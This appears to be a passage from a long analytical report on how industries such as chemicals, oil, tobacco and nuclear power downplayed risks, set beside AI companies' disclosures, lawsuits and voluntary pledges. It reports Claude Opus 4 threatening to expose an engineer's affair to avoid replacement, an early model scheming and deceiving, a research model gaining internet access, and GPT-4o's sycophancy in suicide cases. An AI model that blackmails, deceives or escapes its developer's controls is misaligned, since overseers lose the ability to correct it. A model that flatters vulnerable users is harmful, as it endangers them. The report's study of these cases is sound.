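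The Toxic Substances Control Act already required US companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency when they learned that a chemical posed a substantial risk. In 2004 the agency accused DuPont of breaking that rule, and the company settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million for environmental projects. The settlement was a record civil penalty under US environmental law, but it was less than 2 percent of the roughly $1 billion a year DuPont earned from C8. A penalty of that size gave companies little financial reason to report.

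### Exxon

The best-known accusation of suppression is against Exxon, but its case fits the definition less well because the company's scientists published a good deal of their climate research. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation and points to a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) examines whether the company told the general public the same things as it told scientists and its own managers, rather than whether it suppressed research.

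"Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications (1977–2014)" compared 187 company documents, including 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications and 36 "advertorials", advertisements in the style of opinion articles, which ran in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004. It recorded whether each document acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans, or expressed doubt. It excused doubt that was reasonable at the time, such as doubt in documents from 1990 or earlier that the world was warming at all, because the UN's climate panel first concluded in 1990 that it was. Among documents that took a position, 80 percent of the internal papers and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed ones acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, while 81 percent expressed doubt.

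One researcher coded all the documents, and another independently coded 36 of them. They agreed on 89 percent of the overall ratings, so one person's judgement is unlikely to explain the large gap. A better objection is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. The advertorials before then were Mobil's, while most of the internal papers were Exxon's, so the comparison is partly between one company's knowledge and another's advertising. Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil executive, criticized the paper in a published comment, and Supran and Oreskes (2020) defended it in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*. In a follow-up that treated the companies separately, they concluded "with even greater confidence" that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

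*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested the accuracy of the company's private knowledge by comparing 16 temperature forecasts, found in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003, with the warming that followed. Ten of the 16 (63 percent) matched it within the margin of error. When each graph or table is counted once, instead of every scenario in it, ten of 12 (83 percent) matched.

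They also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a prediction of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one no better than the no-warming prediction scores zero. The forecasts averaged 67 percent, and those from models the company's own scientists had built or run averaged 72 to 75 percent, depending on the measure. For comparison, the forecasts the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent on the simpler measure.

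In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the world lacked "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". By then his company's scientists had been making reasonable predictions for about twenty years. Raymond could not have known how accurate their forecasts would prove, since these were later checked against temperatures up to 2019, but he could have known that they agreed with those of universities and governments.

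Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and anyone could read similar forecasts by independent scientists. Exxon withheld the fact that its own experts agreed with the scientists whom its advertisements and its trade association's 1998 plan sought to undermine. This was not a unique discovery like the one DuPont hid about its workers' babies, but admitting the agreement would have been persuasive coming from an oil company. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral, because both have given expert help to plaintiffs suing oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell oil shares. However, anyone can check the company's forecasts against measured temperatures.

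### What OpenAI's staff could say

Nobody has found documents like these at a frontier AI company, but OpenAI did have contracts that could have kept such findings quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused and said the shares were worth at least 85 percent of his family's wealth.

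Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. The company released former employees from the agreements the same month. In July whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had also required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

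Many companies pay departing staff not to criticize them, often as part of a severance deal. OpenAI's version was unusual because it threatened pay that people had already earned and kept the agreement itself secret. A ban on criticism covers every subject, so it can't be defended as protection for trade secrets. Piper's reporting did not identify a safety finding that the agreements had kept from the public. The agreements are much stronger evidence that OpenAI had the means to silence people than that it had something specific to hide.

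### Research held back

The clearest accusation that an AI company withheld findings concerns jobs. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites data on jobs AI might replace as an example of what the company was guarding. At least two employees reportedly left over the dispute. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), one was Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who resigned that September. He now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangers. WIRED reported that in a parting message to colleagues at OpenAI, Cunningham described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

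OpenAI disputed this. A spokesman told WIRED that the team does rigorous analysis that helps the public understand AI's effects, including where it may cause disruption, and that the company had expanded its economic research. The company's publications lend its side some support. In the same month that Cunningham left, it released GDPval, a test in which professionals compared AI's work with that of human experts on tasks from 44 occupations. They judged the best model's work at least as good on nearly half of the tasks, a result that could worry office workers. But GDPval measured what models can do, not how many people have lost work, so its release doesn't rule out an unwelcome study of job losses.

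WIRED relied partly on unnamed sources, and no one has published the withheld research, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI held it back because it was unwelcome or because it was weak. Companies often reject studies for ordinary reasons. If a former employee released the research with its data, that would settle much of the dispute.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, has tightened its publication rules more openly for competitive reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay before staff could publish strategically important papers on generative AI. This is mostly trade secrecy. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and published it in 2017, which let rivals use it.

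However, one employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had also blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. If the paper was sound and dealt with safety, blocking it was suppression, because the comparison would not have taught anyone how to build Gemini. The same employee said that DeepMind had stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile, so the company may have been avoiding a quarrel in both cases. Someone close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

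### Companies that publish their faults

AI companies also publish findings that cigarette makers would have kept secret. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs in which the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing the model's values, the model threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic also published advice from Apollo Research, an outside testing group, not to release an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived too often.

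Reporting a model's faults in a system card is the opposite of what Johns-Manville did when it described damaged lungs as normal. But an AI company chooses which tests to report and when to publish the card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report until weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A card that lists many faults is good evidence that the company doesn't hide everything, but the company may still have left out a result.

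OpenAI has gone further by publishing an account of problems during training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains such models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. According to Axios, the company had announced an earlier two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on 18 August.

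The incident involved a research model that was not on sale, so outsiders might never have learned of it if OpenAI had not disclosed it. The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour because it gave critics a concrete example of a safeguard failing. But the account is the company's own, so readers have to take its word for how far the model got and whether there were other incidents.

### What the law now requires

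California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this voluntary disclosure mandatory. It covers models trained with very large amounts of computing, and its strictest rules apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a safety framework, covering which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, and a report with each new frontier model. A company may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, but it must explain the omissions in general terms and keep the full version for five years.

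Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that hurts someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that got onto the internet through a software fault and harmed nobody would probably not qualify. The public will see only an anonymized yearly summary of the reports.

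SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not use a contract to stop employees who work on safety risks from telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a serious danger, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. The danger must come from catastrophic risk, which the law limits to very large losses of life or property, so it would not protect an economist who thought his employer was hiding research on unemployment. This part of the law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, as OpenAI's former employees did.

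The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the companies facing the strictest rules. DuPont's penalty was several times larger as a share of its income from C8. A frontier developer would have more to fear from the publicity, or from a court later using the record against it.

A duty to report findings can also encourage deliberate ignorance, because a company that runs fewer tests has less to report. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk but largely leaves the choice of tests to them. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. New York has passed a law similar to SB 53 that takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline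 for reporting incidents.

### Models nobody outside has seen

Hiding a model's faults becomes much harder once a company releases it. Anyone can question a chatbot, and independent researchers do so within hours of its release. Asbestos workers had no comparable test, since the disease took decades to appear and their employer kept the x-rays. AI companies still keep their usage records private, but outsiders can check many of their claims about how a model behaves.

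The public can't test a model that a company is still training or using only internally. Sometimes the company announces what such a model can do, as OpenAI did with o3 months before the public could use it. Outsiders then know that the model exists and how it scored on tests the company picked. They usually don't know what other tests the company ran, what the model did when it failed them, or how much of the company's own work it already does. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, but the public doesn't receive them.

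Outsiders can compare a system card with the previous one and ask why a test has disappeared. They can also ask whether independent testers saw a model before staff began to rely on it, and whether those testers were free to publish. Employees change jobs often, and some talk. But none of this would reliably reveal one damaging result that a few people had agreed not to discuss. Newspapers printed Simpson's letters about asbestos more than forty years after they were written. Most AI companies are about a decade old or younger, so the fact that no similar papers have surfaced is weak evidence that none exist.

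## Counting only some harms and blaming the user

A company can publish everything it knows and still mislead people about the danger. It can choose a measure that leaves out much of the harm its product does, or it can admit the harm and blame people who use the product badly. Both methods work well with true statements, because a reactor accident is unlikely to kill thousands of people in a day and some drivers are reckless.

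### The 1975 reactor safety study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began studying how likely a serious reactor accident was. It wanted a basis for advising Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the work. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final report, known as WASH-1400, in October 1975.

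Rasmussen's team had no record of major accidents to count, so they broke each possible accident into steps whose probability they could estimate. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree traces the failure of one system back to the pump failures, valve failures and human mistakes that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the event tree gives the probability of that accident.

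Suppose a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000, so the reactor will lose its cooling this way once in 10 million years. But if a single cause, such as a fire, also stops both pumps one time in 1,000, the reactor will lose its cooling about eleven times as often. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire in electrical cables that disabled several safety systems at once.

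The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, so 100 reactors would have about one meltdown every 200 years. It expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none. The Executive Summary put the yearly chance of 100 reactors killing 1,000 people or more at about one in a million, roughly the same as for meteorites. In a press release, the commission said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

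The comparison with meteorites counted only people who would die soon after the accident, but a bad reactor accident would kill most of its victims years later, through cancer. For the worst accident it modelled, the team estimated about 3,300 early deaths and about 1,500 cancer deaths a year for some thirty years, or 45,000 cancer deaths in all. The press release mentioned delayed illness in a milder accident, but only to say that most of it would be hard to detect against normal rates. That may be true, but a disease can kill many more people than usual without a noticeable change in national statistics.

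After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. His seven-member group included a Princeton physicist and an employee of the electric utilities' research institute. The NRC (1979) lists what they concluded in September 1978:

- The summary was a "poor description of the contents of the report" and made reactors look safer, compared with other risks, than the study justified.
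- Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft.
- The study greatly understated its margins of error, partly because nobody could put a number on shared causes of failure such as fires.

The group couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. Lewis was blunter about the summary, telling the commission that it was a public statement that reactors were safe, not a summary.

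In January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and stopped treating the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. After that, staff could send out the summary only with the critical review attached. People had already been quoting the summary for three years as proof that reactors were extremely safe. According to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979), Rasmussen himself was still doing so in the autumn of 1978.

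Lewis's group still called the method the best available, and the NRC kept using it. Ten weeks after the withdrawal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down when a valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments. Rasmussen's full study had found that small leaks and human error were more likely causes of a meltdown than a large pipe bursting. Readers who saw only the comparison with meteorites would not have learned this. The summary's broad message has held up better than its numbers, since nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal.

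### Light cigarettes

Cigarette makers relied on a measure that left out how people actually smoke. When smokers began to fear cancer in the 1950s, the companies sold them filters. Lorillard advertised the filter on its Kent brand as the greatest health protection in cigarette history, although the filter contained asbestos until 1956. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission used a standard test to compare brands. A machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff from each cigarette once a minute and collected the tar, the residue that carries most of the cancer-causing chemicals. Companies printed the results in their advertisements.

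Cigarette makers lowered the machine readings of light brands largely by punching tiny holes in the filter, so that the machine drew in air along with the smoke. But smokers' lips and fingers cover some of the holes, and smokers who want their usual dose of nicotine take bigger puffs or smoke more cigarettes. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Judge Kessler concluded in 2006 that the companies knew smokers compensated in this way but still promoted light brands as less harmful, to keep worried customers from quitting. Congress banned the words "light", "mild" and "low" on cigarette packs from 2010. The companies switched to colours, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

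Nobody had to falsify the tar readings for light cigarettes. The machines really did collect less tar, but people didn't smoke the way the machines did. An AI company could make the same mistake, honestly or not, by testing how a model answers one direct request when troubled users talk to it for hours. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. A low rate of harmful answers in a system card is reassuring only if the tests resemble the way people use the model.

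### Drivers, litterers and drinkers

For decades American carmakers, and the safety organisations they supported, taught the public that crashes were the fault of bad drivers. Their remedies were driver education, better roads and stricter policing. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that this left out a second collision, in which the people inside hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. Even when a driver caused the crash, the car's design often determined whether anyone died.

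General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president apologized to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Congress passed a law on vehicle safety standards that September. The US road death rate per mile driven is now less than a quarter of what it was in 1966. Safer cars are not the only reason, since roads, emergency medicine and attitudes to drink-driving have improved too. Nader overstated part of his case. A government study in 1972 found that the Chevrolet Corvair, the car he attacked most famously, handled about as well as its rivals.

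The packaging industry blamed litter on the people who dropped it. In 1953 Vermont banned the sale of beer in throwaway bottles, and the same year can makers, bottle makers and other companies founded Keep America Beautiful. Its best-known television advertisement, from 1971, showed an actor dressed as a Native American weeping over rubbish thrown from a car. The slogan was "People start pollution. People can stop it." People do drop litter, but they had dropped far fewer bottles when they got a deposit back for returning them. Packaging and drinks companies fought laws to bring deposits back, and several environmental groups left Keep America Beautiful in the 1970s because its leaders opposed such laws.

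Alcohol companies tell customers to drink responsibly, usually without saying what that means. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that 87 percent of the alcohol advertisements they examined in American magazines from 2008 to 2010 carried a responsibility message. None of the messages defined responsible drinking or suggested when not to drink, and most helped to promote the brand. The companies have a strong financial reason to be vague. In England, researchers estimated in 2018 that people who drank more than the official guideline accounted for about two-thirds of the industry's revenue, so the industry would have lost much of its income if everyone had followed the guideline.

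Carmakers, packagers and brewers all favoured remedies that left their products unchanged. Driving lessons cost a carmaker much less than redesigning a steering column, though they can still do some good.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

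- given someone expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Applied to some invented cases, the definition works like this:

| Case | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
| --- | --- |
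| A model helps a terrorist make a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes |
| A model acting without supervision does $2 billion of damage in one cyberattack | Yes |
| Sixty people die by suicide in one year after separate conversations with a chatbot | No |
| A chatbot makes a million users slightly lonelier | No |
| Banks use a model that wrongly refuses loans to thousands of people | No |

Harm spread thinly over many people can be very large in total, as low-level lead poisoning was, without causing an incident that meets the definition.

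OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework set a far higher bar. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracked biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and left it to the company's rules on how people may use its products. That September, Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its framework, though only where it could do severe harm on a large scale.

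There are good reasons for a narrow threshold. After a single death, a court can compensate the family and the company can fix the product, but neither would help much after an engineered pandemic. Developers also need to know exactly which test result requires them to hold back a model, and a framework covering every harm would probably be full of vague promises. Lawmakers can deal with other harms separately. In 2025 California also passed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI has backed a proposed Parents and Kids Safe AI Act.

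The argument for a narrow threshold depends on those other rules working and on companies not presenting the threshold as a measure of general safety. If a company announces that a model is below every threshold in its framework, many people will assume that it is safe for a depressed teenager, even though the framework didn't cover that. Some critics go further and argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

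OpenAI does measure some harms outside its framework. In October 2025 it estimated that in any given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since many were probably already in distress when they opened it. OpenAI also announced that it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard tests for new models. A company trying to hide the problem would not have published that estimate. Having published it, OpenAI could not claim to be unaware of the problem after October 2025.

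### The chatbot lawsuits

Lawsuits over suicide and self-harm are testing whether ordinary law covers harms the frameworks leave out. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Adam had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that it isolated him from his family, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death.

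The Raines are suing for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which holds a maker responsible for a defective product even if the maker took reasonable care. Courthouse News quotes their claim that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever Adam told it.

OpenAI replied that November that ChatGPT had not caused the death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company's two main factual claims were that Adam had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times.

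OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to TechSpot. The company's terms bar people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and bar anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

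The evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts bears directly on what caused his death, and a jury should hear it. The 100 referrals are also directly relevant, although his parents say he easily got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions. The claim that his use was unforeseeable is much weaker, because OpenAI had a rule against that very use and ChatGPT gave Adam a suicide hotline number. But lawyers usually list every defence they can, in case the court later bars one they left out, so the claim is poor evidence of what OpenAI's managers think.

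Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports the suits' claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and please users. OpenAI had withdrawn one update to GPT-4o that April because it flattered people too much.

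A California court joined twelve cases into one proceeding in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death in conversations about Stoic philosophy, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he wrote about suicide. If their account is right, the parental controls and other changes OpenAI had made months before his death, in response to the Raine suit, were not enough.

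The number of lawsuits doesn't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. About 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some of those who died would have been using it whatever it told them. Chatbots may also have persuaded some people to get help, and those people have no reason to sue. Researchers could compare users' records with death records, but only if OpenAI let them.

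OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The families argue that it is a product, and that OpenAI's choice to favour emotional closeness over safety was a design defect. An earlier ruling in Florida helps them, though it doesn't bind a California court. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI there in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge treated the chatbot as a product and let most of the claims go ahead. The judge also rejected, at that stage, the argument that free speech rights protect a chatbot's output. No jury heard the case. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

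State governments have since sued as well, starting with Florida on 1 June 2026. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. Eight more states sued on 14 October, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* covers another suit from Texas.

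The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists examples of what the states call a façade of safety, including an unfulfilled pledge to give more computing power to safety research and an app rating that presented ChatGPT as suitable for 12-year-olds. Under consumer protection law, a state can often win by showing that such claims were likely to mislead, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. These suits therefore bear more directly than the families' cases on whether the company distorted the public's view of the risk.

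At the start of December 2026, OpenAI and the families were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product. In a separate federal case over two deaths, a judge refused in April to wait for the California proceeding, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Each case that goes forward could make internal documents public, as the tobacco cases did.

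### When blaming the user is fair

A US federal appeals court decided this question for cars in 1968, after a Corvair's steering column struck the driver's head in a head-on crash. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design for collisions because cars are not meant to be crashed. The judges ruled that crashes are foreseeable, so a carmaker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries.

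In 1978 California's supreme court heard the case of a driver who died when he was thrown from his car. His family blamed a defective door latch, while General Motors presented evidence that he had been drunk and had not worn his shoulder belt. The court ruled that a jury could divide the responsibility, so a careless user's family would receive less money but the maker would still pay for its share. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, juries in the San Francisco cases could probably divide responsibility in the same way.

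Blaming the user is fairest when they understood the danger, could easily have acted differently, and did something the maker had no reasonable way to prevent. OpenAI has a better case for blaming the user in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A man who sets out to murder people is to blame for the murders, but OpenAI's responsibility also depends on what he typed and whether it revealed his plan.

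A suicidal 15-year-old is in a very different position, because he may not be able to judge the danger or stop, and the company can see the words that reveal it. OpenAI could still show that it did what could reasonably be expected, or that the death would have happened anyway. But it can't show either by citing a clause in its terms of use, because a company that expects some users to break a rule still has to consider what its product does when they do.

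A company's actions after it learns of misuse are better evidence of its intentions than its lawyers' arguments. Carmakers blamed drivers and fought seat belt rules for decades. OpenAI blamed Adam Raine in court, but it had announced parental controls within weeks of his parents' lawsuit.

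## Offering voluntary pledges in place of rules

OpenAI announced its parental controls before any law required them. Companies often go further and make voluntary pledges, which are public promises about their future conduct that no law obliges them to make or keep. Cigarette makers made one in 1954 when they promised to fund research, and AI companies made others in the safety policies they began publishing in 2023.

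There are two common explanations of why industries make pledges. One is that companies can act sooner than lawmakers and know the technology better. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*, a study of drug advertising in Canada, gives the case for industry codes, which is that they cost governments less and that companies have more up-to-date knowledge of their trade. The other is that a pledge heads off a law, because politicians see less need for a rule if the industry seems to have dealt with the problem. Both explanations can be true of the same pledge.

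According to the Canadian study, even a code adopted in good faith may stop the worst excesses in advertising but allow practices that benefit every firm. For example, if a code lets companies present statins as useful for more patients than the approved product information supports, all statin makers gain.

### The cigarette advertising code

After the Surgeon General's report of January 1964, the Federal Trade Commission proposed requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements, and held hearings. Within a month of the hearings, the nine major cigarette makers announced an advertising code. Time magazine called it a clear attempt to forestall or at least soften the commission's controls.

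The code was strict on paper. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, it prohibited advertising aimed at people under 21 and positive health claims. The industry hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to administer the code and gave him the power to fine violators up to $100,000.

The commission ordered the warnings anyway that June. The industry got the starting date postponed and then persuaded Congress to replace the order with a weaker law, according to a history in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. The 1965 law required packs to carry a mild caution that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Until at least 1969, it barred federal commissions, states and cities from requiring any other label, or any warning in advertisements. The code may have helped the industry in Congress, but tobacco also had powerful allies there, so it is unclear how much the code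 mattered.

Richards, Tye and Fischer (1996), in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, reviewed 32 years of advertisements and concluded that companies had regularly violated the code's main provisions. That conclusion is open to some dispute, because whether an advertisement appeals to teenagers is partly a matter of judgement and Tye had founded a group that campaigned against teenage smoking. It is harder to dispute their finding that the industry quietly dismantled the code's enforcement arm soon after adopting the code, and left enforcement out of the 1990 revision. The industry continued to cite the code as proof that it advertised responsibly.

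Internal tobacco industry documents from other countries reveal more about motive. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a 1995 letter saying a planned code could serve as "a demonstration of responsibility with Government". In 2000, when health officials were discussing an advertising ban, people working for the industry planned to list practices they could concede, "preferably voluntarily", to settle the matter "for many years to come". In India, the industry promoted its own code before the health ministry introduced a bill in 1994. It rejected a stricter code from the country's advertising standards council that banned celebrity testimonials and models holding cigarettes, according to *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*. These documents date from thirty years after the American code, so they are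 only indirect evidence of what its founders intended.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Americans already thought badly of chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

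Responsible Care set out more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but did not require specific results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

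King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked by comparing members with non-members across 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms up to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that American factories had reported to the government since 1987, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

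Firms that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members. When King and Lenox compared all the firms, members improved more slowly than non-members. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies only on firms that joined or left during the study. Neither comparison showed that members improved faster.

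The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully report great progress. But non-members began cutting emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure at the firms outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier, and that emissions data don't cover other parts of the programme, such as emergency planning.

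They attribute the result partly to the common code, which made it harder for outsiders to tell which firms were serious. Every member could point to the same membership, whereas without the code each firm would have responded to public pressure in its own way. The association later required outside auditors to certify members' management systems.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical companies with the nuclear operators, who set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. From these two cases King and Lenox suggest that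 pledges may need to be backed by penalties from "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the industry but can find out what each firm is doing.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple the following July. The companies promised, among other things, to have people try to make their models misbehave before release, to report on the models' abilities and limits, and to protect the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

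*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

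The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish evidence, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some signatories barely develop models and had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues also can't tell which actions the companies would have taken without the pledges. Their firmest finding is that the White House set up no way to monitor the promises or inform the public about them. After more than a year, outsiders still could not tell whether a company with a low score had broken its promises or had kept its actions private.

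### Safety frameworks and their revisions

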